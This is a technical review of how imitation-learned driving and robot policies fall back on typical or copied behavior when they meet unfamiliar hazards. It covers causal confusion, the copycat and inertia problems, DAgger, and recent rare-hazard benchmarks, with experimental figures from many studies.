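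On four datasets, the reward predictor abstained more often as the images became less familiar. An ordinary classifier never abstained, because "abstain" was never the right label in its training data. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward predictor did increasingly better than the classifier as the images became less familiar. Its rewards came fairly close to those of an idealized system whose confidence the researchers had calibrated on the unfamiliar images themselves. The ordinary classifier is a weak baseline, though. With these rewards, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds 80 percent, so the natural comparison would be a classifier that abstains below that level without being calibrated on the unfamiliar images. Kang and colleagues did not test one, and they say their method probably does not beat the best existing methods.

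The approach may not carry over easily to driving, because cruising is nearly always right, while a blind guess among ten classes is usually wrong. Suppose cruising earns 1 point when it is safe and loses 1,000 when the car should have braked, stopping scores 0, and 0.03 percent of steps require braking. The average reward for cruising is 0.9997 − 0.3, or about 0.7, so the network would still default to cruising. The penalty would have to exceed about 3,300 points before stopping became the default. Driving logs also provide less information about rewards than labeled photographs do. A photograph's label determines the reward for every possible answer, but a driving log does not show what would have happened if the driver had not braked.

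Pretraining changes which training examples determine a network's default output. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) finetuned an older language model, Llama 2 7B, on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but the answers to questions outside the model's knowledge were always B or C. On new questions it could not answer, the model divided its probability between B and C. Its default was therefore the best constant prediction for the unfamiliar part of its finetuning data, rather than for all of it.

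The same study labeled the unfamiliar questions in a trivia dataset "I don't know", and the model learned to say this for new questions it could not answer. When the same number of "I don't know" labels were assigned to random questions, the model's use of the phrase no longer depended on whether it knew the answer. The experiments were all on text, but if pretrained driving policies behave similarly, a modest number of cautious demonstrations in unfamiliar scenes could affect the policy more than their share of the dataset suggests.

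### Policies that replay a demonstration

Some robot policies appear to have a different default. He, Liu and colleagues (*Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, 2025) trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup, using one demonstration at each of 30 positions on a table. They then put the cup between those positions, moved it through an area with no demonstrations, and slid it out of the fixed camera's view. In other tests they left the cup in a training position but changed the lighting, added objects such as a hammer, or replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog.

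To detect copying, they compared each action sequence with the two most similar sequences in the training data:

similarity = 1 − (distance to the nearest sequence) / (distance between the nearest and second-nearest sequences)

An exact copy of a demonstration scores 1, and a movement halfway between two demonstrations scores 0.5. If two demonstrations are 10 centimeters apart, a movement 1 centimeter from one of them scores 0.9. Scores stayed close to 1 in all the tests. When the cup stood between training positions, the arm repeated one of the neighboring demonstrations instead of aiming between them. With the cat and the dog, it still performed a cup grasp from the training set.

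He and colleagues concluded that the policy works like a lookup table: it finds the training image most similar to the current one and replays the actions that went with it. They then built an actual lookup table. A small network converts the camera images and the gripper's position into a list of numbers, and is trained to give similar numbers to altered copies of the same moment and different numbers to different moments. The system stores these numbers for every training frame, then at run time finds the closest stored frame and plays back the recorded movement. The lookup table grasped the cup as reliably as the diffusion policy in familiar positions, which shows that lookup is enough for the task. It took about 0.009 seconds per decision, compared with 2.65 for the diffusion policy. The similarity scores are better evidence that the diffusion policy itself works by lookup.

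An explicit table can also flag unfamiliar inputs, as many other detectors can. If even the closest frame's similarity to the input is below a threshold, the system flags the input and the robot switches to a safe behavior. In one comparison on seven unfamiliar scenes, a version that used only the images flagged all seven at a threshold of 0.9. At 0.75, it flagged two and found the correct movement in the other five. The diffusion policy, which has no such flag, replayed the wrong movement in two of the seven.

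### How far the lookup account reaches

Thirty demonstrations is a very small dataset, and copying depends on the amount of data. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* measured this on an artificial task. A diffusion policy trained on 1,000 examples mostly reproduced stored actions when queried at its training observations. With 100,000 examples, it hardly ever did, and it matched the demonstrator's range of choices well. The policy trained on 1,000 examples also copied less as the query moved away from its training observations, which is some evidence against the idea that policies copy stored actions on unfamiliar inputs.

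A policy's output on unfamiliar inputs also depends on how long it is trained. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, trained two diffusion policies on separate sets of 200 demonstrations of the same threading task. On new observations, the policies' outputs at first became more similar, then diverged as each policy fitted its own demonstrations more closely. The error on new data rose most where there were few similar training observations. In simulated manipulation tasks, longer training could also raise a policy's average success rate while eliminating its occasional successes from difficult starting positions. The version with the best average may therefore be worse at the hard cases than an earlier one.

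Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) offer a rival account in *Much Ado About Noising*. They argue that on unfamiliar observations, such policies still produce the kind of movement an expert makes, though not necessarily one close to any single demonstration. On this view, a robot arm shown a strange scene would still reach smoothly, but possibly in a way that nobody had demonstrated.

The type of policy also matters. *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, a later version of the lookup-table study, trained three kinds of policy on the same data. The diffusion policy copied demonstrations. ACT, a transformer that outputs short sequences of actions, blended them and coped poorly with unfamiliar scenes. GR00T, a pretrained VLA, also blended them but remained robust. In slides on the work, He, Sznaier Camps and colleagues (2026) describe GR00T's behavior in unfamiliar scenes as a mix of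 blending and memorization. Other VLAs sometimes repeat whole training movements.

### The average or the nearest case

Reverting to the average and replaying the nearest case are both fallbacks to typical behavior, but they lead to different mistakes. Suppose a self-driving car encounters a fallen tree and later a flooded underpass, and neither is in its training data. A policy that reverts to the average cruises both times. A policy that replays the nearest case might treat the tree as a parked truck and steer around it, which could be fine, but treat the flood as wet asphalt and drive in.

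A policy that outputs the average action and one that replays the nearest case also respond differently to new data. If 300 steps in a log of a million show braking, adding 100 steps of braking for floods raises the share of braking only from 0.03 to 0.04 percent. This barely changes the average, but it gives the policy that replays the nearest case examples of floods to copy.

The result with cat and dog pictures fits neither pattern neatly. He and colleagues report that the diffusion policy, given unfamiliar images, reverted to "one or two fallback action sequences". That is nearly a constant output, as Kang and colleagues would predict, but each sequence is a complete demonstration rather than an average of several. The average of 30 grasps spread over a table would take the gripper somewhere near the middle, whether or not a cup was there.

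For hazards in ordinary surroundings, defaulting to the nearest training example is the greater worry. A stationary car on a familiar street hardly makes the image unfamiliar, so the signal is unlikely to fade. But if most of the image matches an empty street, the nearest training example may be one in which the driver kept going. How often that happens depends on how much weight the network's measure of similarity gives to the few pixels that contain the obstacle. The experiments with image classifiers and the cup-grasping policy didn't test this, because almost all their unfamiliar inputs either left the right answer unchanged or had no right answer.

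## Causal confusion and copying the previous action

A policy can also drive into a hazard on a familiar street because it bases its actions on the wrong part of the input. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings closely, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on. When a pedestrian steps into the road, nobody has braked yet, so the light is off and the car keeps going.

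This is called causal confusion. The policy acts on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action instead of on its cause. The light predicts braking better than a pedestrian does because it comes on whenever the driver brakes, including for trucks and red lights. Held-out recordings don't expose the mistake because a human driver controlled the light in those too, whereas on the road the policy's own actions control it. Extra information can therefore improve a policy's predictions while making its driving worse.

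De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in five simulated tasks, including a hopping robot and three Atari games. They trained policies with the same kind of network on the same demonstrations, but gave only some of them the demonstrator's previous action as an extra input. In the games, this input was a number in the corner of the screen. The policies with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they predicted held-out demonstrations better but scored lower when they played.

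Wang and colleagues, whom de Haan and colleagues cite, found a similar result for driving in a realistic video game. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one without them. But it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely.

An input can mislead a policy without revealing a past action. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a simulated robot that walks through a windy maze with a compass that the wind disturbs. Policies trained by ordinary imitation rely on the compass and steer the robot into walls when the wind changes direction. Policies trained without the compass find their way using the robot's position, joint angles and velocities.

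### Finding the cause by trial

Recordings alone may not show which input matters, because a policy that relies on the light and one that relies on the pedestrian can fit them equally well. A trial drive separates the two, since the first policy never starts braking. The fix that de Haan and colleagues propose uses such trials:

1. Divide the input into *n* variables. Each may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. With only a pedestrian and a light, there are four.
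2. Train one network on the demonstrations while hiding a random set of variables at each step. The network also receives a list of which variables are hidden, so it learns a policy for every set.
3. Run policies with different sets, record the total reward of each run, and estimate how much each variable helps. Keep the set that does best.

An alternative version of the third step asks an expert for the right action in the situations where the candidate policies disagree most.

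On the two simplest tasks, trial runs recovered the true causes and most of the lost performance within tens of episodes. They also removed the effect of the extra input in Pong and one other Atari game, but the expert version did not work on the Atari games. Both versions did worse when the researchers scrambled the variables so that each one mixed causes with distractions, which is a serious limitation for policies that work from camera images. Trial runs also have to include the hazard, because if no pedestrian ever steps out, a policy that ignores pedestrians earns as much reward as one that responds to them.

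### The copycat problem

The most common distraction is probably the policy's own last action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call reliance on this action the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They argue that it arises when the expert's actions change slowly and the input reveals the previous one. In driving, two consecutive camera images are enough to reveal it, because they show whether the car is moving.

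Suppose an expert changes action on 1 step in 100. In a recording of 10,000 steps, a policy that always repeats the expert's last action is right 9,900 times, or 99 percent of the time, but it is wrong at all 100 changes, the only steps that required a new decision. A second policy, which responds to the scene and is right 98 percent of the time at every kind of step, scores lower because it makes 200 errors, even though only about 2 of them are at changes.

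The copying policy's 99 percent accuracy depends on taking the previous action from the expert's recording. When the expert starts braking, the policy is wrong for one step, then right again because the recorded previous action is now "brake." In use, the policy copies its own last action, so if it starts out cruising, it never brakes.

Real policies copy less completely than this. Wen and colleagues measured copying in six simulated robots by training a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six, the cloned policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's, and for the hopping robot the prediction error was about an eighth as large. Policies whose actions were more predictable tended to earn less reward. One walking robot fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some instances of another robot never started moving.

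Copying the previous action is a form of fallback to typical behavior, where "typical" depends on what the policy was just doing. A policy that copies keeps a moving car moving toward the pedestrian and a stopped car stopped. The stopped case helps distinguish copying from defaulting to the most common action overall, which would usually make the car drive off.

### Stopped cars that stay stopped

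Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, call this failure the inertia problem. Their policy received a single camera image and the car's speed. In the training data, a car waiting at a red light nearly always stays still at the next time step, so the policy learns to associate low speed with not accelerating. The researchers counted a simulated drive as an inertia failure if the car stood still with no throttle for at least the last 8 seconds before time ran out.

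They trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. The share of drives that ended this way rose with the amount of data, and the policies trained on only 10 hours did best in most conditions. The extra hours of similar driving added little variety and strengthened the link between low speed and staying still.

To weaken the link, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image. This forces the network's visual features to include signs of how fast the car should be moving, such as open road or a green light. Some cars still failed to restart, but the success rate in dense traffic rose from 28 to 42 percent in the training town and from 13 to 24 percent in a new town with new weather.

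Making a policy more willing to move can also cause crashes. In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) measured how often cars got stuck or hit another car in 100 simulated drives. An existing imitation policy got stuck in 40 percent of drives and hit another car in 25 percent. A car that kept a constant speed never got stuck, but crashed in 71 percent. A variant of the researchers' own method crashed in only 4 percent, because it got stuck in 77 percent.

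Their full method reduced both failures, to 6 percent stuck and 14 percent crashed. It compresses an overhead view of nearby vehicles into 128 variables and uses a statistical test to select those that help predict the expert's speed. The test selected two, both related to the cars ahead. But a version that used all 128 variables did almost as well, with a combined failure rate of 22 percent, compared with 20 percent for the full method. Selecting causes mattered more when the researchers adapted the policies to a third town with only 100 examples, where the rate was 29 percent with selection and 38 percent without it.

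### Compounding errors and DAgger

Copying is especially harmful because each action affects the next input. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) bound this effect in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. A cloned policy that errs with probability *ε* in situations the expert encounters can make up to *T*²*ε* mistakes on average over *T* steps.

For example, let *ε* be 1 in 10,000 and *T* be 1,000. If errors had no lasting effect, the policy would average 0.1 mistakes per run. Now suppose that one error puts the policy in unfamiliar states, where it gets every later step wrong. The average rises to about 48, because roughly one run in ten includes an error and the first error comes, on average, about halfway through. The general bound is 100.

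Ross and colleagues address this with DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and repeat from the second step.

This also breaks the correlation behind the copycat problem. A demonstration of a light turning green contains one step at which the previous action was "brake" and the right action is "accelerate". If the learner keeps braking at the green light for 200 steps, the expert's answers provide 200 such examples.

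Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In a kart-racing game, training on more laps of expert driving did not reduce the number of falls from the track, because the laps were too similar to show how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so no demonstration showed what to do right next to one. DAgger's early policies also got stuck, but later ones learned to jump free from the actions the expert chose in those positions. The inputs included Mario's last six actions, so copying previous actions may have contributed to the cloned policy's failure.

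DAgger's guarantee replaces *T*²*ε* with roughly *uTε*, where *ε* is the error that the best policy the model can represent would make in the situations reached during training, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, *u* is small and the total penalty grows only in proportion to *T*, but *u* can be as large as *T* if one wrong action wrecks the car, and then the guarantee is no better than *T*²*ε*. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally do not have.

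The guarantee is therefore weakest for irreversible mistakes. DAgger also gathers expert answers only in situations the learner reaches, and a car practicing on ordinary streets will seldom reach a flooded underpass. De Haan and colleagues found that DAgger needed hundreds of expert queries to match their method on the simplest task and tens of thousands on the hopping robot.

Letting an untrained policy reach dangerous situations is risky. *Aero-VPA* (2026), a paper on drone flight, describes variants of DAgger in which a learned safety policy or a human decides when the expert takes over. In the paper's own system, a planner with extra information labels every situation the drone reaches and takes control when a safety check fails.

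### Removing the shortcut

Other remedies use only recorded demonstrations. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) compared several of them in the driving simulator CARLA. Each policy attempted 25 routes in each of four kinds of weather, and the table gives the number of successful drives out of 100, averaged over three training runs. The table also includes DAgger, which had 150,000 expert answers, for comparison.

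| Method | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 37.6 | 13.1 |
| Current and past images | 67.1 | 34.1 |
| Past images randomly hidden in training | 70.1 | 35.6 |
| Adversarial removal of the previous action | 58.0 | 31.2 |
| Extra weight on steps where the action changes | 74.4 | 41.9 |
| DAgger | 69.7 | 42.7 |
| Residual action prediction | 78.1 | 52.0 |

Dropping the history, the simplest remedy, made driving much worse in these experiments. Chuang and colleagues did not give any policy the car's speed, and a single image does not show how fast anything is moving. Randomly hiding past images during training made little difference.

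Removing one input that reveals the previous action may also leave another in place. The drone policy in *Aero-VPA* copied its last velocity command. When the researchers withheld that command, the policy relied on the measured velocity instead.

Wen and colleagues keep the history but try to remove what it reveals about the previous action. One network, the encoder, converts recent observations into a list of features. A second network predicts the next action from these features. A third, the adversary, is trained to recover the previous action from the same features, while the encoder is trained to make it fail. The correct next action is usually the same as the previous one, so removing all information about the previous action would also remove information needed to predict the next. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action, so that the encoder isn't rewarded for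 removing information the two actions share.

In a simulated hopping robot that received joint positions, the full method raised the reward from 293 to 1,086, compared with the expert's 1,780, but it also made predictions worse. A version with only the adversary had about ten times the prediction error of ordinary cloning on held-out data but earned more than twice the reward, so a developer who selected policies by prediction error would have rejected that version. The method works less well on images, and in CARLA it did slightly worse than ordinary cloning.

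Residual action prediction instead changes what the history has to predict. Chuang and colleagues use two networks:

- The memory network receives the current and past images and predicts the difference between the expert's current and previous actions.
- The policy network receives the current image and the memory network's internal features, and predicts the action itself.

If the expert was braking and continues to brake, the difference between the two actions is zero, so knowing that the car was braking does little to help the memory network predict it. The network has to detect signs of change, such as a light turning green. Training the policy network does not alter the memory network, because that could reintroduce the shortcut of copying the previous action. Without this separation, successes in dense traffic fell from 52 to 45.

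Chuang and colleagues also ran a counterfactual test. At moments when the car was moving and the policy chose to keep going, they replaced all the past images with copies of the current one, as if the car had been standing still. The road ahead was the same, so the car should still have kept going. The ordinary history policy switched to stopping in 40.9 percent of cases, compared with 16.2 percent for residual prediction. Residual prediction considerably reduced copying but did not eliminate it, and nearly half the drives in dense traffic still failed.

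History can still mislead recent robot policies. Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *BPP* that the underlying problem is coverage, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length and expert demonstrations show very few of them. They tested this on a simulated robot that had to keep track of how many buttons it had pressed while entering a seven-digit password. Training its network to output this number improved accuracy on new expert recordings, but on the robot's own runs, accuracy fell from 86 to 18 percent and the success rate from 56 to 19 percent.

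Policies trained to predict 50 future actions at once relied less on misleading patterns than policies trained to predict 10. One likely reason is that copying the previous action predicts long sequences poorly. If the action has an independent 1 percent chance of changing at each step, repeating the last action correctly predicts the next step 99 percent of the time, but all of the next 50 steps only about 61 percent.

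Sobol Mark and colleagues also used a vision-language model to pick out a few key moments, such as each button press, and replaced the full history with them. On real robots, this gave success rates 70 percent higher than the best alternative. However, someone must define the key moments for each task, so they may not include an unforeseen hazard.

### The same history with a different goal

Most driving recordings cannot show whether a planner copies past motion, because the recorded future usually continues the recorded past. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) built a closed-loop benchmark in which the past no longer determines where the car should go. They started with 3,888 scenes from Waymo's recordings of real traffic, each with one second of past motion. They then searched the lane map and added other destinations that the car could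 reach from the same starting point by turning, changing lanes or going straight, which produced 9,096 scenarios.

The imitation planner MTR reached the goal in 51.0 percent of the original scenes but only 20.6 percent of the expanded set. Zhou and colleagues consider this comparison unfair because MTR does not receive the goal. They therefore used whichever of MTR's six proposed paths ended nearest the goal, which raised the success rate to 30.8 percent. A planner that combined imitation with reinforcement learning reached the goal in 49.6 percent, but it also collided and left the road more often.

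The drop is consistent with copying but does not prove it. MTR may instead have been unable to produce a usable path for an unusual turn. The combined planner also received the goal as an input, so its advantage may not come entirely from relying less on the past.

### High scores without cameras

Copying can also inflate scores in open-loop tests, because the car's recent motion reflects what the human driver was doing. Suppose a driver traveling at 10 meters per second has just begun braking at 3 meters per second squared for a pedestrian. A planner that receives only speed and acceleration can calculate that the car will travel 16.5 meters in the next three seconds, instead of 30. It matches the human's response without any information about the pedestrian. In a closed-loop test, no human would have started braking, so the planner would continue at 10 meters per second.

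In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) built such a planner for nuScenes, a widely used set of real driving recordings. Ego-MLP, a small network, received the car's speed, acceleration, heading and a command such as "turn left", but no images. Its plans were on average 0.35 meters from the recorded path over three seconds. VAD and UniAD, two well-known systems that used cameras, had errors of 0.37 and 0.46 meters when they received similar information about the car's motion. All three had similar collision rates. One reason Ego-MLP did well without images is that 73.9 percent of the data is straight driving, where continuing as before is usually enough.

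Li and colleagues then gave VAD blank images. Its ability to detect objects fell to zero, but its average error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 meters. The share of plans that hit another object rose from 0.33 to 0.54 percent. When they restored the real images but halved the speed VAD received, the average error rose to 3.19 meters. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the blank-image result, because any sensible plan has to start from the car's current speed. The blank-image result shows more clearly how little the average error depends on seeing the road.

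The difference between Ego-MLP and UniAD was clearer when Li and colleagues counted how often plans crossed the edge of the road, which happened in 2.9 percent of cases for Ego-MLP and 1.6 percent for UniAD. A system that uses the right information can also score worse on average. Adding map information to a simple camera-based planner reduced its collision rate in turns from 2.25 to 0.78 percent, but made straight driving worse. Since turns were only 13 percent of the test scenes, the overall collision rate rose from 0.59 to 0.89 percent.

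## Driving policies tested on rare hazards

A planner can score well on nuScenes without responding to hazards. To test planners on rare hazards, researchers therefore either search much larger driving logs for unusual events or create the hazards, in a simulator or by editing camera images.

### How rare the long tail is

In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched the logs of the robotaxi company Waymo. They sorted unusual driving into categories such as construction zones, cyclists, debris and vehicles cutting in, then used rules to pick out the relevant moments, mostly from automatic labels of nearby objects and their movements. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of recent driving, the rules selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1 percent. Human reviewers kept about 30 percent of that, or 0.03 percent of the total. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would cover about four miles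 in such situations.

The figure depends on Waymo's criteria, which include flooded roads and cyclists losing control, but also merging on a freeway and meeting a group of cyclists. It covers all the categories combined, so each kind of hazard is rarer than the figure suggests.

Rarity on the road also differs from rarity in a policy's training data. The published dataset contains 4,021 short recordings, 2,037 of them for training. The training recordings contain unusual situations far more often per mile than Waymo's cars encountered them.

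### Rating plans instead of measuring distance

Distance from the recorded path is a poor measure of how well a plan handles a hazard, because several responses may be safe. Suppose a driver steered 2 meters to the left of a fallen ladder. A plan that passes 2 meters to the right of the ladder is also safe, but it is 4 meters from the recorded path, so it scores worse than a plan that drives over the ladder, which is only 2 meters away.

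NAVSIM, another benchmark built from real recordings, checks whether a plan would cause a collision. The check requires the positions of everything on the road, and labeling software has trouble with something like a flock of birds. NAVSIM also penalizes leaving the road, even though that may be the safest choice in an emergency.

Xu and colleagues instead had people rate possible responses:

1. A labeler finds the moment when the hazard has become visible and the car is starting to respond.
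2. A motion-prediction model generates up to 64 paths for the next five seconds. From a varied sample of these, raters choose three, including at least one good one.
3. Each path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency.
4. A policy's plan receives a path's rating if it stays close to that path. The score falls quickly with distance from the rated paths, but never below 4.

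Xu and colleagues found only a mild correlation between the ratings and the distance measure among 19 entries on the public leaderboard. One entry, WayNet, had one of the smallest distance errors but a lower rating than most of the others.

The ratings can also miss late braking. For a car traveling at 11 meters per second or more, a plan counts as close if it is within 4 meters of the rated path lengthwise after three seconds and within 7.2 meters after five. A car could therefore stop several meters past the safe point and still receive the full score.

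The minimum score also makes failures harder to see. A policy that earned 10 in 60 percent of scenes and missed every rated path in the other 40 percent would average 7.6. In October 2026, *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* reported the best published score so far, 8.135, ahead of the next best method's 8.079. Neither score measures how many hazards the plans would have hit.

As on nuScenes, copying past motion could raise the score, because the car may already be braking at the moment that labelers choose.

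A low rating on this benchmark is therefore compatible with every explanation of failure. To distinguish between the explanations, the dataset would need an ordinary counterpart for each hazard, and it has none. The benchmark is also open-loop, because simulating realistic camera images required too many resources.

### Hazards in simulated traffic

*Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) reports closed-loop tests of two driving policies in the CARLA simulator: SimLingo, which relies on cameras, and LEAD, which also has lidar and radar. The 100 test routes contain work zones, jaywalking pedestrians, and people hidden behind vehicles or buildings. The driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. LEAD scores 94.70 on Bench2Drive, a standard set of CARLA routes, but 39.95 on Safe2Drive. SimLingo scores 85.07 on Bench2Drive and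 41.00 on Safe2Drive.

| Hazard | Routes | LEAD: score | LEAD: routes with a collision | SimLingo: score | SimLingo: routes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work zones | 75 | 39.11 | 36% | 33.29 | 45% |
| Jaywalking pedestrians | 10 | 40.64 | 70% | 55.76 | 50% |
| Hidden road users | 15 | 43.66 | 60% | 69.71 | 40% |
| All | 100 | 39.95 | 43% | 41.00 | 45% |

Work zones dominate the overall scores. If the three kinds of hazard counted equally, SimLingo would score 52.9 instead of 41.0. It succeeded on 80 percent of the routes with hidden road users, compared with 67 percent of routes on Bench2Drive.

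In many of the failures, the car also got stuck or wavered rather than driving normally into danger. LEAD got stuck on 33 of the 100 routes and SimLingo on 19, which is closer to the inertia problem. On one stormy route with a running child, LEAD alternated between braking and accelerating for 1.2 seconds after the child came into view, then hit the child at 20.7 kilometers per hour.

SimLingo hit the child at 35.9 kilometers per hour, 0.65 seconds after the child became visible. At that speed, a car travels about 6.5 meters in 0.65 seconds and needs about 6.2 meters to stop under hard braking (8 meters per second squared). Even an instant response would barely have prevented the collision, so SimLingo's high speed before the child appeared mattered at least as much as its failure to brake.

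Safe2Drive shows that these failures aren't artifacts of open-loop scoring. The hazards may not have caused the whole drop from the Bench2Drive scores, though, because those scores come from different routes. Sahu and colleagues also describe the hazards as common in ordinary city driving, so their results apply more to demanding situations than to rare ones.

Fail2Drive, the benchmark by Gerstenecker and colleagues, has the matched cases that Safe2Drive lacks, pairing 100 routes that contain something unusual with 100 ordinary ones at the same places and with the same traffic. When something the car had to brake for looked unusual, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian, the combined scores of the four strongest policies fell by an average of only 7.2 percent. When the policies had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, the average drop was 33.6 percent, well below the 53.6 percent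 reported earlier for cases in which the right behavior was rare in training. The first drop should have been larger if unfamiliar sights simply made the policies' outputs erratic.

One of the four, PlanT 2.0, receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so a failure to detect them can't explain its mistakes. Its score still fell by 69.5 percent when trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road. At roadworks, it scored 100 when traffic cones lined the site and 0 when Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones but left the large warning sign in the road. PlanT could evidently steer around roadworks, but it did so in response to the cones rather than the blocked lane.

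A planner with hand-written rules and the same access to object positions lost only 1.7 percent of its score on the unusual routes, so they were not too hard to drive. But Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to CARLA, whose scenes are simpler than real streets.

### Erasing pedestrians from real images

In the pedestrian-removal study described earlier, Yang and colleagues found genuine avoidance in only 15 of 787 cases (1.9 percent). The cases came from 246 NAVSIM scenes in Singapore in which someone was near the car's path:

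1. They outlined the pedestrian in the front camera image and filled the area with plausible background. A separate detector found the pedestrian in all the original images, but in only 8.5 percent of the edited ones.
2. They ran six policies on both versions. The car was standing still in most of the recordings, so it usually had no reason to react. To create more cases that required a reaction, they repeated the test with the input speed set to 4 and 8 meters per second. This gave 246 × 6 × 3 = 4,428 cases.
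3. They kept the 787 cases in which the plan made from the edited image came close to the pedestrian's actual path, and compared it with the plan made from the original image.

For each policy, the median gain in clearance was between 0 and 3 centimeters. The artificial speeds don't seem to explain these small gains, because plans avoided the pedestrian at the same rate at the recorded speeds (only 1 of 53).

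Driving on was probably not the right choice in most cases. On a separate set of nuScenes images, Yang and colleagues measured how much safer a plan became when the pedestrian was visible, on a scale from −1 to 1. The policies scored between 0.00 and 0.10. The paths human drivers took scored 0.57, although those paths may have differed from the policies' plans for reasons unrelated to the pedestrian.

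The policies did respond to other changes in the images. When Yang and colleagues darkened the nuScenes images to resemble night, every policy's plans moved at least twice as far as they did when a pedestrian was erased. Three policies planned to drive faster in the darkened scenes, one of them by 37 percent. A cautious driver would slow down, so these changes are evidence of erratic output.

The unchanged plans could equally mean that the policy failed to perceive the pedestrian or that it fell back on typical behavior. The test is also open-loop, so a policy that doesn't react in one frame might still brake half a second later.

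Unfamiliar surroundings explain only part of the result. On the Singapore scenes, only SimLingo, which trained in CARLA, was outside its training domain, yet the other policies also rarely avoided pedestrians. But on the nuScenes images, four of the six policies were outside their training domain, so unfamiliar cameras and roads may partly explain the results of the comparison with human drivers and the response to darkness.

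Ordinary benchmark scores were a poor guide to how policies performed near pedestrians. Six policies' rankings on NAVSIM's score over all 783 Singapore scenes were essentially unrelated to their rankings on the 246 scenes with a pedestrian nearby. AutoVLA, a vision-language-action driving model, ranked first overall but fifth near pedestrians.

*ExceptionDrive* inserts hazards such as a collapsed road surface or a blocked lane into nuScenes images. It contains 3,181 pairs of original and edited scenes. All seven planners tested on it entered the hazardous area in more than 78 percent of the edited scenes, and the worst did so in 92 percent.

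These planners reacted somewhat to the hazard, shifting their plans by an average of 1.3 to 2.2 meters, mostly along the direction of travel. Impromptu VLA's plans moved the most, but it was not the safest planner. In the benchmark paper's examples, some plans stayed close to the original path and hit the hazard, while others shifted too little or in the wrong direction. Staying close to the original path fits either fallback or a failure to detect the hazard, and shifting in the wrong direction fits erratic output. This test is also open-loop, and planners might respond differently to a real hazard than to one added by image editing.

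### Recent speed outweighs the obstacle

Researchers have to look inside the network to tell whether it fell back on typical behavior or failed to perceive the hazard. In the matched scenes described earlier, Cercola and colleagues found that 58.1 percent of Alpamayo-1.5's plans ran into the obstacle's space, even though a decoder could detect the obstacle in the network's visual signals and the network could plan a safe stop. The decoder scored 0.998, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At six new sites, with different roads and scenery, 65.0 percent of the plans did. Cercola and colleagues conclude that the obstacle has too little influence on the plan, which they call a perception-action binding gap.

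To find out what influenced Alpamayo's plans, researchers removed one input at a time from 120 real clips that NVIDIA, its developer, had labeled as long-tail events. The clips showed work zones, dense pedestrian traffic and unusual behavior by other vehicles. Removing the car's recent motion changed the planned movement along the road about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras. For steering, the cameras mattered much more relative to recent motion, at least in a similar test on more ordinary clips.

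The twelvefold difference doesn't by itself prove that the policy copies its past motion, since any sensible plan depends on the car's current speed. In 273 real scenes with a stationary object ahead, the planned distance was strongly related to the car's speed but not to the object's distance. But most of these objects were cars parked at the curb, and none required braking, so a good driver would show much the same pattern. The matched scenes, in which the obstacle required a different speed, are better evidence of a fault.

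Cercola and colleagues used closed-loop reconstructions of real drives to test whether the policy would correct its late braking in time as it got closer to an obstacle. In 24 scenes, they placed a stationary vehicle 40 meters ahead in the car's lane. The share of runs with a frontal collision rose from about a quarter to about four-fifths. When the obstacle was 8 to 24 meters away, the car could still have stopped by braking gently, at no more than 1.4 meters per second squared.

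An inserted vehicle might look unnatural, so a stricter test used vehicles that were already in the recordings. In each of 38 scenes, the vehicle ahead drove on as recorded in one run and stopped at a point on its recorded path in the other. In 24 of the scenes, the car had to brake to avoid the stopped vehicle. Alpamayo slowed by about 2 meters per second compared with the matched run, but still hit the stopped vehicle in 13 of the 24. It never hit the vehicle in the runs where that vehicle drove on.

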